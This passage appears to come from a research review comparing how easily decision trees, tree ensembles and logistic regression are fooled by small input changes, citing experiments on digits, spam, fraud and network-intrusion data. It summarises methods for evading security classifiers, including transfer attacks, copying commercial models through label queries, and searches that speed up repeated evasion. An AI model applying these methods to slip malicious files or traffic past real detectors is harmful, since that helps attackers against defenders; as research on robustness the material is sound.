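The exact search had not finished on this ensemble after a day, so the team ran it for an hour and reported the smallest change it had found. The true distances are the same or smaller. The gain under L0 may therefore be smaller than reported, and the losses under the other measures are at least as large as reported.

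*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that the losses occur because boosting never revises a tree once it is in the ensemble, so the earliest trees, which trained on few or no altered images, remain weak points. In that paper, choosing every tree's splits to account for an attacker raised the average L-infinity change on the same task from 0.064 to 0.315.

### Images crafted against a different model

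Papernot and colleagues used all ten MNIST digits and 50,000 training images to compare five kinds of model: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a single decision tree, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Like logistic regression, a linear SVM classifies by a weighted sum, but it is trained to leave a wide gap between the classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image.

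They knew of no existing attack on single decision trees, so they devised one. It starts at the leaf that the input reaches and moves up to the previous split. If the other side of that split contains a leaf with a different label, the attack changes the features needed to send the input there. Otherwise it moves up another level and repeats the search.

The attack is not designed to minimise the change. Two leaves can be neighbours in the tree but far apart in feature values, because the threshold between them may be far from the input. Yang and colleagues later compared this attack with an exact search on nine datasets and found that the attack's average L-infinity change was between 1.2 and 5 times as large as necessary. The single tree was therefore even easier to evade than the 2016 attack suggested.

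In the transfer experiment, the tree was the most vulnerable target. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which model the attacker had crafted them against. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%. Of the images crafted against logistic regression, the tree misclassified 87.42%, the linear SVM 91.43%, and a vote among all five models 44.14%.

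The 87.42% figure is weaker evidence against trees than it seems, because the attack on logistic regression raised or lowered pixel values by as much as 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. Changes that large will cross many of a tree's thresholds even if they weren't designed to fool the tree. Measuring how much the design mattered would require a comparison with random changes of the same size. The rates also include images that the model would have misclassified without an attack, and a single tree typically misclassifies more than a tenth of MNIST digits.

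On the paper's L1 scale, the attack on the tree changed images by 1.05% on average, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the other models. Papernot and colleagues chose 11.5% as a common size so that the attacks would be comparable, but they could not adjust the tree attack to match it. The difference is therefore not evidence that logistic regression needed eleven times as much change. The attack on logistic regression also spreads its changes over all the pixels, which is the best strategy under L-infinity but inefficient under L1. Small changes were nonetheless enough to fool the tree.

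### Transfer between models of the same kind

Logistic regression was the easiest to evade when the attacker developed the altered images on another model of the same kind. For each technique, Papernot and colleagues trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 images, altered images to evade each model, and tested those images on the other four. More than 94% of the altered images transferred between logistic regression models, meaning that the second model also misclassified them, compared with at least 49% between neural networks. Decision trees, linear SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant.

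Logistic regressions trained on similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that lowers one model's score lowers the others' as well. Trees trained on slightly different data can have quite different splits, which makes it harder for an attacker to evade one tree by practising on another. Some of the trees' resistance may also come from the attack itself, because its small changes are less likely to cross a threshold in a different tree.

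An experiment in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) supports the explanation based on different splits. The researchers used Kantchelian's exact method to craft inputs against the best-fitting tree on each of six datasets, then tested those inputs on other trees that fit the data almost as well. Trees that differed more from the attacked tree tended to classify more of the inputs correctly, with a rank correlation that was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. On two datasets, though, some trees with no measured difference from the attacked tree also did well.

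An attacker without a suitable practice model can try to build one by querying the target for labels. Trees were also harder to copy this way. Logistic regressions that Papernot and colleagues trained as copies matched a target logistic regression on 72% to 84% of test images, but matched a target tree on only 34% to 42%. Neural networks made better copies of both, matching the logistic regression on 82% to 89% of images and the tree on 49% to 63%.

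They also attacked two commercial services that trained models on customers' data without letting customers choose the type of model. They used 800 queries to build a logistic regression copy of each service's model. Images crafted against these copies fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. They then found in Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, while Google had not disclosed its method. The changes to the images were again large, up to 0.3 per pixel.

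However, the tree gains little protection when an attacker can only make a poor copy of it. The altered images that fooled the tree 87.42% of the time were made using a logistic regression trained on the same digits, rather than a copy of the tree. An attacker who can make changes that large may not need to know much about the target.

### One tree or many?

Papernot's result for a single tree is weak evidence about the ensembles that most security products would use, and later work gives no simple rule for predicting an ensemble's robustness from a single tree's. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, boosted trees were slightly harder to evade than a single tree on a breast-cancer dataset, where the exact attack needed an average L-infinity change of 0.201 for four boosted trees and 0.173 for the single tree. They were slightly easier to evade on a diabetes dataset, where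 the attack needed 0.047 for 20 boosted trees and 0.060 for the single tree. Adding more trees generally made boosted models more robust on images of digits and clothing, but less robust on some other datasets.

Random forests looked harder to evade than single trees in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, where the same black-box attack needed a larger change on the forest for eight of nine datasets. On census-like or medical data with few features, averaging many trees may smooth out some of the thresholds that make a single tree easy to fool. But the attack may also have overestimated the smallest change needed by more on the forests, for which an exact search was too slow. On the 1,000 boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, the same method found an average change of 0.168, more than twice the true minimum of 0.064.

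### Logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest in 2026

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10 at several perturbation budgets. The researchers trained the models on up to 15,000 images and averaged the results of three runs. They used two L-infinity attacks, one that makes the whole change in a single step and one that takes several smaller steps. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under whichever attack lowered it more.

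| Largest change per pixel | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 75.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.02 | 77.3% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 10.7% | 41.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 28.8% |

Logistic regression was more robust than the forest at the two smaller budgets, 0.01 and 0.02, and less robust at the two larger ones, 0.05 and 0.1. The attacks need gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the input, and a forest has no usable gradients because its output changes in jumps. The researchers therefore crafted the forest's images against a separate logistic regression and then tested the forest on them. An attack aimed at the forest itself could only have lowered its accuracy further, so its weakness at the smaller budgets is real, but its lead at the larger ones might disappear under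 a better attack.

The forest lost almost 35 percentage points when no pixel changed by more than 0.01, even though the change was not designed for it. One plausible reason is that most pixels in a digit image are completely black. If a split's threshold is just above zero, brightening a black pixel very slightly is enough to cross it. This would also explain why increasing the budget to 0.02 did so little extra damage.

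The result was reversed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With changes of up to 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell only from 41.1% to 40.3%, while logistic regression's fell from 35.6% to 0.2%. Photographs have few large areas of pure black, so the trick that seems to work on digits would not work there. But all three models were poor at this task to begin with, and the forest again faced only transferred images, so its small drop in accuracy does not show that it is hard to evade. The near-total collapse of logistic regression is still informative.

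The linear SVM has the same kind of flat boundary as logistic regression and was almost as accurate on MNIST, but at a budget of 0.02 it was 23 points less accurate. That gap is larger than the one between logistic regression and the forest at the same budget, so how a model learns its weights can matter as much as whether it is linear or made of trees.

A budget of 0.1 was enough to bring logistic regression down to 1.9%, so the 0.25 that Papernot and colleagues allowed in their 2016 transfer experiment was probably far more than most images required.

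### From pixels to security features

Kantchelian and colleagues chose digits partly because each pixel is a feature that can change independently of the others. Few security datasets have such independent features. A detector might store a file's type in several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be 1. An attack that raises the "PDF" column to 0.3 while "Word" stays at 1 produces a record that no real file could have. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) note in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that many evaluations include such invalid records in their scores. Their testing tool gives these records less weight.

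A valid switch from one type to another changes two columns at once, so against a logistic regression the attacker gains the difference between the two columns' weights, which may be small even if one weight is large. In a tree that tests only the "Word" column, the switch still crosses the threshold, and the second column has no effect. One more constraint in the integer program can enforce valid switches, so an exact attack on an ensemble need not produce impossible files. Attackers also cannot make tiny changes to yes-or-no features, so they lose the advantage such changes gave them against the forest on MNIST.

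## Why can small changes overturn a decision tree?

In the 2016 digit experiments, very small changes to the input altered the predictions of tree models. The causes are partly how training picks a tree's thresholds and partly the shape of the finished tree. Some causes follow from the definition of a tree, so they apply to every tree. Researchers have measured others on particular datasets, and a few are still guesses.

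### Training ignores how close the data lie to a threshold

Training builds a tree one split at a time. The algorithm tries many features and thresholds, scores each candidate split, and keeps the best. The score is often based on Gini impurity, which for a group of inputs is 2p(1 − p), where p is the malicious share. Gini impurity is 0 when every input has the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. A split's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes, and lower is better.

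Suppose a detector has these eight files to learn from:

| File | Label | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Benign | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Benign | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Benign | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Malicious | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Malicious | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 7 | Malicious | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 8 | Malicious | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Splitting on A at 0.50 separates the labels perfectly, so its impurity is 0. Splitting on B at 0.50 groups file 4 with the malicious files, so its impurity is 5/8 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2. Training therefore chooses A, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.05 gets all four malicious files past the detector. The split on B raises a false alarm on file 4, but the same attacker would get no malicious files past it, because that would take changes of at least 0.30.

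A deeper tree would lose this advantage. To separate file 4 from the malicious files, training would add a split on A at 0.50, and a change of 0.05 would again be enough to overturn the tree's decision.

The score ignores distance because its formula contains only counts of labels. If file 4's value for A were 0.10 instead of 0.49, the split at 0.50 would score the same. Information gain, the other common score, also uses only counts. Vos and Verwer cite a finding that the two scores behave differently in only 2% of cases. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* illustrates the problem with ten points. The split that training selects is 80% accurate, but an attacker can move every point across it and reduce its accuracy to zero. Another split is 70% accurate, and the same attack doesn't reduce its accuracy.

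Logistic regression does take distance into account during training, because its measure of error keeps shrinking as a correctly classified input moves away from the boundary. To separate the eight files by A alone, it would need a very large weight on A, since A's values span only 0.08, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages that.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary trees put their boundaries closer to real data than they need to. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, scaled the features of 13 datasets to run from 0 to 1. In one, Ionosphere, the closest two examples with different labels were 0.80 apart under L-infinity, so a boundary midway between the classes would leave every training example a margin of at least 0.40. The ordinary tree's average evasion distance was only 0.15. The comparison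 is loose because that average comes from test inputs rather than training examples, but the gap is large.

### Crossing a threshold switches the input to another subtree

When an attacker lowers one feature of a malicious file, a logistic regression still counts all the other suspicious features toward its score. In a decision tree, if the change crosses a threshold, the file goes down another branch and the tests on the old branch no longer apply. The file's other features cannot return it to the old branch, however suspicious they are. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a small change in a feature tested at the top of the tree can send the input to what is in effect an entirely different model.

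A decision tree compares feature values with thresholds, so a small change that moves a value across a threshold can send the input down a different branch. Not every crossing changes the label, since the new branch may also end in a malicious leaf.

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a risk score, which adds up points for the conditions an input meets. In one of their models, being 75 or older adds 2 points and having been called before adds 4, and the model predicts that a client will open a bank account if the total exceeds 7. A risk score can be written as a tree in which both branches below every split are the same, so crossing a threshold changes only that condition's points.

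Their risk score had a larger average L-infinity evasion distance than the ordinary tree on all seven datasets with non-binary features. But they also added noise to the risk score's training data to make it more robust, and on the diabetes dataset the risk score was only 65% accurate, which is no better than always guessing the more common label. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much harm switching between subtrees does.

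### One feature separates sibling leaves

Two leaves are siblings if they hang from the same split. If they have different labels, an attacker can move any input from one to the other, and so change its predicted label, by changing a single feature. Suppose the split sends inputs left if feature i is at most t. Raising feature i to just above t moves an input from the left leaf to the right leaf, and lowering it to t does the reverse.

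1. The input has already passed every earlier test on the path. Any earlier tests on feature i limit it to a range, and t lies inside that range, because training only makes splits that leave some examples on each side.
2. The attacker raises feature i to just above t and leaves the other features alone. The new value is still inside the range, so the input passes all the earlier tests again.
3. At the last split, the input now goes right and reaches the leaf with the other label.

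The same argument works from right to left. The L0 distance is therefore 1, and the other three distances are at most the gap between the feature's value and t.

The small tree from the previous two sections tests features A and B, and both of its pairs of sibling leaves have opposite labels. An attacker can therefore change the classification of any input by changing one feature. In any tree, the deepest split has two leaves below it. If both leaves had the same label, the split would not affect the classification and could be removed. So a tree without such redundant splits has at least one pair of sibling leaves with different labels.

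In *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Buijs (2020) found that most malicious leaves shared a parent with a benign leaf, even in shallow trees. This counts leaves, not inputs, so it doesn't give the share of malicious files that one change can get classified as benign.

The proof also doesn't limit how large the change may need to be. A file might be 0.6 away from the threshold, or the split might use a feature the attacker can't alter. In an ensemble, the result holds for each tree separately, but the other trees may outvote the one that changed.

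### A few features can carry the decision

An attacker has fewer features to change if the decision depends on only a few. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) used Kantchelian's exact method to craft 10,000 evasions on each of two datasets, MNIST and a web spam collection. The share of features that changed in more than 5% of the evasions was below 10%. The method minimised the L-infinity distance, which doesn't penalise changes to extra features, so the concentration on a few features probably reflects the models more than the attack. On MNIST, though, some of this concentration is to be expected, because pixels at the edge of the image are almost always black and don't help a tree tell digits apart.

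Cascioli and colleagues then made the search 7.7 times faster on average by holding the rarely changed features fixed and removing every branch that the input could no longer reach. Any evasion that works on the pruned ensemble also works on the full one. An attacker who has already evaded a detector many times could presumably speed up the search the same way.

### The three factors in the Delft thesis

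Buijs proposed that a tree's robustness depends on three factors:

- how many different features appear on the paths to benign leaves
- the shortest distance from malicious leaves to the regions that the tree labels benign
- the share of malicious training examples inside those benign regions

The third factor concerns malicious inputs that the tree misses before anyone alters them, so it affects the evasion rate but not the evasion distance.

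To test the factors, Buijs trained 100 trees on each of two datasets, diabetes and wine, and calculated rank correlations that held the other factors constant. On diabetes, trees that forced an attacker to change more features also tended to require a larger total change, with a correlation of 0.57. On wine, the correlation was −0.25, and the plot showed no clear relationship. The share of malicious examples in benign regions was correlated with the rate of missed malicious inputs on both datasets, at 0.41 and 0.73.

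The distance between leaves showed no correlation with robustness, because it hardly varied. Sibling leaves touch at their shared threshold, so the shortest distance was close to zero in nearly every tree. Buijs then modified the trees by drawing a tight box around the benign training examples in each benign leaf and treating everything outside it as malicious. This raised the average L1 evasion distance on all five datasets. Choosing splits that left a wider gap between the threshold and the box raised it further on all five. On diabetes, the evasion distance rose from 0.057 for an ordinary tree to 0.091 with the boxes and 0.250 with the wider gaps, but accuracy fell from 75% to 65%.

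This experiment is better evidence for the distance factor than the correlations are for the other two factors. However, the altered trees are no longer ordinary trees, and none of the five datasets came from a security system. One class in each dataset stood in for the malicious inputs.

### Deep trees and crowded thresholds

A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, while one of depth 9 can have 512. More leaves divide the same input space into smaller boxes, so an input is more likely to lie close to a boundary.

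In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) varied the depth of random forests and searched for the L-infinity change that would overturn about 10% of each forest's correct predictions. As they increased the depth from 3 to 9, this change generally became smaller on three datasets, which covered census records, credit applications and card fraud. They found no clear pattern on Ionosphere, which has only 351 examples, and suggest that small trees already learn all they can from so little data.

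For tuned forests, Gerlach and colleagues found changes ranging from 0.06 on the credit data to 0.00015 on the fraud data. In a later test on the fraud data, a change of 0.00015 cut a standard forest's median accuracy from 77% to 10%, a far larger drop than they had aimed for. But a fraudster may not be able to exploit this, because the researchers replaced categories with consecutive numbers. Some tiny numerical changes may therefore correspond to a switch between categories or to no real category.

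Gerlach and colleagues varied the number of trees in an ensemble from 5 to 125 and found little or no effect on its fragility once there were enough trees. Adding trees puts more thresholds near each input, but crossing any one of them then changes a smaller part of the ensemble's total.

The 1,000 boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s fit this explanation. If their roughly 19 splits per pixel were evenly spaced, every pixel value would be within 0.05 of a threshold, and most would be much closer, yet fooling the model took an average change of 0.064. Real thresholds are not evenly spaced, but these rough numbers suggest that an attacker usually has to cross many of them at once. The idea that crowded thresholds make ensembles fragile is therefore still a conjecture, whereas some measurements support the effect of depth.

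Dividing space into boxes can make a classifier fragile even when the data are easy to separate. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) compared nearest-neighbour classifiers with histogram classifiers, which divide space into a grid of boxes and give each box one label. On data with a clear gap between the classes, the nearest-neighbour classifiers were robust but the histogram classifiers were not. The comparison with trees is only partial because a tree, unlike a histogram, uses the labels to decide where to place its boundaries.

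### Glitches

In some places, a tree ensemble's output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call these places glitches. Their example is an admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

To define a glitch, they take three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which are identical except that one feature increases from each to the next. The output at x must be either lower than at both of the others or higher than at both. The size of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

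min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|

A boosted model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant has a glitch in how it uses one feature. The feature measures indentations in the outlines of cells, and more of them usually point to cancer. But as it rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the predicted probability of malignancy falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Dividing the smaller jump, 0.42, by the total distance, 0.0032, gives the glitch a size of about 130 in the feature's own units. Three oncologists confirmed that this behaviour was an anomaly.

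The example may not correspond to a real patient, since one of the fixed features is a standard error of −0.6, and standard errors cannot be negative. But the model treats all values of that feature below its lowest threshold the same way, so a non-negative value might produce the same glitch.

Logistic regression cannot have glitches, because its output either only rises or only falls as one feature increases. Chandra and colleagues prove that a glitch in a tree model requires two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. They state the result for thresholds in two different trees, but both can be in the same tree. In the small tree from the previous two sections, if B is 0, raising A from 0 to 2 changes the score from −2 to 1 and then to −1.

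They also prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four levels deep. Like Kantchelian's, the proof turns a 3-SAT problem into an ensemble. It adds an extra feature that makes the output jump down and up again only if the problem has a solution. Their search still handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, though it sometimes ran out of time before finding the largest glitch.

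Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. An ordinary boosted model for web spam had them in 98 of its 99 features, and one for diabetes had them in all eight. These counts cover the whole input space, including places where no real input would fall. Around actual test inputs, glitches were much rarer than other small changes that flip the prediction. For one model with 1,000 trees, the search found 2,352 test inputs with such a change nearby, but no glitches. The comparison is uneven because a glitch involves one feature while the other search could change all of them, but glitches are clearly not the main reason that small changes flip predictions. The researchers suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not yet tested this.

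### When small changes fail

A random forest averages its trees' predictions, which can smooth out the jumps in each tree. If 80 of 100 trees vote "malicious", an attacker must change at least 30 votes to reach a tie. Averaging works best when the trees differ, because an input that fools one tree is then less likely to fool the rest. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes this effect.

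Buijs compared single trees with forests of five trees, using an exact attack on both. The average L1 evasion distance was seven times larger for the forest on breast-cancer data (0.298 against 0.042) and more than twice as large on diabetes data (0.147 against 0.057), but slightly smaller on wine data (0.036 against 0.050). Some of the gain may come from depth, since the single trees could be up to ten levels deep and the trees in the forests only five. Averaging also does not guarantee robustness, since the 80-tree forest that Kantchelian and colleagues tested was easy to evade.

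A wide gap between the classes also helps, at least in principle. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that if every feature lies between −1 and 1 and examples with different labels are at least 2r apart in L-infinity distance, some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies every training example correctly, where d is the number of features. They prove this by dividing each feature into bins about r wide, and they note that the resulting tree is robust at every training example.

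Such a tree may be far too large to use. For some well-separated data with d features, any tree that beats guessing by one percentage point needs at least 0.01 × 2ᵈ nodes, which is more than ten million for 30 features. Ordinary training also doesn't search for the tree with the widest margins. Some datasets have almost no gap between classes. In Spambase, a dataset for spam filtering, the closest two emails with different labels were 0.00006 apart, and the ordinary tree's average evasion distance rounded to 0.00.

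A change too small to cross a threshold does not affect the output of a tree or an ensemble, because the input stays in the same leaves. In the eight-file example, an attacker limited to changes of 0.25 would gain nothing against the split on B. In a logistic regression, however, changing any feature with a nonzero weight alters the score.

An attacker can't exploit a threshold on a feature they can't alter, however close it is. This may explain a result from Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which tested a random forest and a boosted ensemble that detect attacks in network traffic. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, by as much as roughly doubling a typical one. An exact search proved that, for at least 99.8% of the attack records, no permitted change would hide the record from the forest. The figure for the boosted trees rounded to 100.0%.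 Zaro had not expected the ensembles to hold up so well, and suggests that many of their splits use features the attacker can't alter, such as the server's replies. That explanation is plausible but unverified.

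## When is logistic regression the more fragile of the two?

Logistic regression can be far easier to evade than a tree when an attacker can alter many features slightly, because the effects add up in the model's score.

### Many small changes in one direction

The gradient of a logistic regression's score is its vector of weights, which is the same for every input. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε therefore needs to compute only one perturbation, which lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. Unless some features are already at the end of their range, no other change within this limit lowers the score of a malicious input more. With a decision tree, the best change depends on which leaf the input is in.

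Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the damage grows with the number of features. If a model has n features and its weights have an average magnitude of m, shifting every feature by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by εmn.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92, which cuts a probability of 0.95 to 0.27. If each pixel changed in a random direction, the score would typically move by only about 0.14.

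Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that a change this large is fair because nearly all pixels in these images are black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. Most images probably needed a much smaller change, both here and in the 2016 transfer experiment, which allowed changes of the same size.

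### Linearity as a general explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes can fool neural networks because the networks are too linear. Engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, and the small effects of the changes then add up as they do in logistic regression. Researchers had first suspected the networks' extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

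To support their view that linearity makes models vulnerable, Goodfellow and colleagues treated a neural network as if it were linear and computed the whole perturbation in one step. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, misclassified 99.9%. A radial basis function network, whose response fades as an input moves away from a central point, misclassified 55.4%, and its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that linearity also explains why altered images that fool one neural network can fool another, as happens between logistic regressions.

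Non-linear models can also be fragile, and tree ensembles are an example. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that their boosted trees were even easier to evade than their neural network, despite being extremely non-linear.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the claim that linearity makes neural networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. Many networks divide their inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the cause, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This objection is serious but perhaps not fatal, because the path between the two images can cross many regions and the network can still respond almost linearly if its slope barely changes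 between them.

Neither objection applies to logistic regression, because its score is exactly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model cannot keep its output constant near each training example and still give different examples different outputs. A tree can, because its output is constant within each leaf.

### One strong feature and 100 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple kind of data on which small changes to the inputs ruin a linear model's accuracy. In a version with 101 features, the label is +1 for malicious inputs and −1 for benign ones, and the two are equally common. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 100 features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 for malicious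 inputs or −0.3 for benign ones.

A tree with one split would use the strong feature, which makes it right 95% of the time, compared with only 62% if it split on a weak feature.

A linear model can instead average the 100 weak features. Averaging cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the mean at 0.3 times the label. The model makes a mistake only when the average falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so it is right 99.87% of the time.

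If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6, shifting all the weak features moves the mean for malicious inputs from 0.3 to −0.3, and the linear model's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The tree keeps its 95% accuracy because the attacker can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.4, which does not cross the threshold at 0.

If an attacker can instead change only one feature, but by as much as 2, the tree is the more fragile model. Flipping the strong feature fools the tree every time. Changing one weak feature by 2 moves the average by only 0.02, so the linear model is still right 99.74% of the time.

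A real logistic regression would use the strong feature as well. With unlimited training data, it would give that feature a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and each weak feature a weight of 0.6. This makes little difference to the outcome:

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Every feature moves by up to 0.6 | One feature moves by up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.74% |
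| Logistic regression on all 101 features | 99.95% | 0.24% | 99.1% |
| One-split tree on the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |

With more weak features, an even smaller change is enough. If there were 10,000 of them, each with a mean of only 0.03 times the label, their average would again be right 99.87% of the time, and shifting each by 0.06 would again reduce that to 0.13%.

### Accuracy that depends on weak features

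The tree withstands the small changes in this example because it does not use the weak features, and a logistic regression that used only the strong feature would withstand them too. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can be both very accurate and robust on such data. If the attacker can shift each weak feature by twice its mean, a model with an error rate of at most δ without an attack has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A model that is 99% accurate without an attack is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. This limit applies to boosted trees too, since they could reach 99% only by using the weak features.

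Ordinary training can lead logistic regression to give some weight to every feature that is even slightly informative, while a shallow tree has room for only a few. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear SVM trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under one, and they say the proof is easy to adapt to logistic regression. The proof requires slightly stronger weak features than the example has, with means of at least 0.4 when there are 100 of them.

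A similar pattern appeared with handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label. Training it on only the more informative pixels made it robust without any special training method. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

Other work describes which features a linear model should drop. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best linear classifier against L-infinity changes when the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means. Each feature's weight is its mean moved towards zero by the attacker's budget, or zero if the mean is smaller than the budget. With a budget of 0.1, a feature with a mean of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.2, while one with a mean of 0.08 gets none. A budget of 0.6 would eliminate all 100 weak features in the example.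 In the models analysed in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the conflict between accuracy and robustness likewise comes entirely from useful features that are easy to shift.

### A limit on all linear classifiers

Sometimes no choice of weights makes a linear classifier both accurate and robust. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a limit on robustness that depends on the distance between the two classes' averages.

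The reasoning is short if the classifier makes no mistakes and the classes are equally common. Every malicious input then lies on one side of the boundary and every benign input on the other, so the average L2 distance to the boundary is half the gap between the two class averages, measured perpendicular to the boundary. That gap cannot exceed the straight-line distance between the averages.

For a classifier that makes some mistakes and has a bias of zero, the limit is:

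average evasion distance ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₋₁‖₂ + 2MR

Here μ₁ and μ₋₁ are the class averages, R is the error rate, and M is the greatest distance any input can be from the origin. A more general version, with extra terms, covers unequal classes and other biases. The limit holds however the classifier was trained, so it applies to both logistic regression and linear SVMs.

The limit applies only to L2 changes and assumes that inputs have a maximum length, M. It constrains the average distance to the boundary, so some inputs may be much further away. It is most informative for accurate classifiers, because mistakes loosen it quickly. If M is 1, an error rate of 5% adds 0.1 to the limit.

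Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. In the four-pixel version, each image has two bright pixels and two dark ones. They add 0.05 to every pixel in the vertical images and subtract 0.05 from every pixel in the horizontal ones, so the vertical images are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier cannot detect the direction of the line, but it can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness. Every image is then only 0.1 from the boundary, and no other error-free linear classifier has a larger average distance. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction, which raises the distance to 0.71.

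A tree can also detect the direction by checking only whether two pixels in the same column are both bright or both dark. With thresholds at 0.5, every image would be at least 0.45 from the boundary. But ordinary training would not produce this tree, because a first split at 0.5 leaves one vertical and one horizontal image on each side, which does not reduce impurity. Training would split at 0 or 1 instead, and the finished tree would leave three of the four images 0.05 from a threshold. On those three images, the trained tree is easier to evade than the linear classifier.

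In an experiment on telling 4s from 5s, Fawzi and colleagues scaled every image to a length of 1. A linear SVM had a test error of 7.0% and an average evasion distance of 0.08. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72, so the linear SVM's boundary was much closer to the images than it had to be. An SVM with a curved boundary had a test error of 0.5% and an average evasion distance of 0.32. The search for the smallest evading change was approximate for the curved model, so the true gap in evasion distance may be smaller.

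They conclude that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task. This fits the linear SVM, but flexibility alone does not make a classifier robust. The boosted trees in the 2016 digit experiments were flexible and still easy to evade.

### Sparse weights and even weights

The attacks a logistic regression resists depend on how it spreads its weight across features. In the example with 101 features, a large enough L1 penalty would remove all but the strong feature. The model would then make the same decisions as the one-split tree, so its accuracy would be 95% when every feature moves by up to 0.6 and 0% when one feature moves by 2.

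Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a model spreads its weight:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d × ‖w‖∞)

The average absolute weight divided by the largest equals 1 when all d weights are the same size and 1/d when only one is nonzero. Multiplying this ratio by d gives the model's L1 evasion distance divided by its L-infinity evasion distance, if features can move without limit.

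They also use an earlier proof that, for linear SVMs, penalising large weights is equivalent to training against a certain kind of worst-case change. The best penalty depends on how the attacker's changes are measured:

| Attacker's budget | Matching penalty on the weights | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest absolute weight | Even weights |
| L2 | L2 norm | Many moderate weights |
| L-infinity | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Many weights of zero |

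An L1 penalty is thus the natural choice against an attacker who changes every feature a little, though it is harmful against one who changes a few features a lot. The equivalence concerns a shared budget for changes to the training data, so it does not guarantee how far an attacker must move each new input to evade the classifier.

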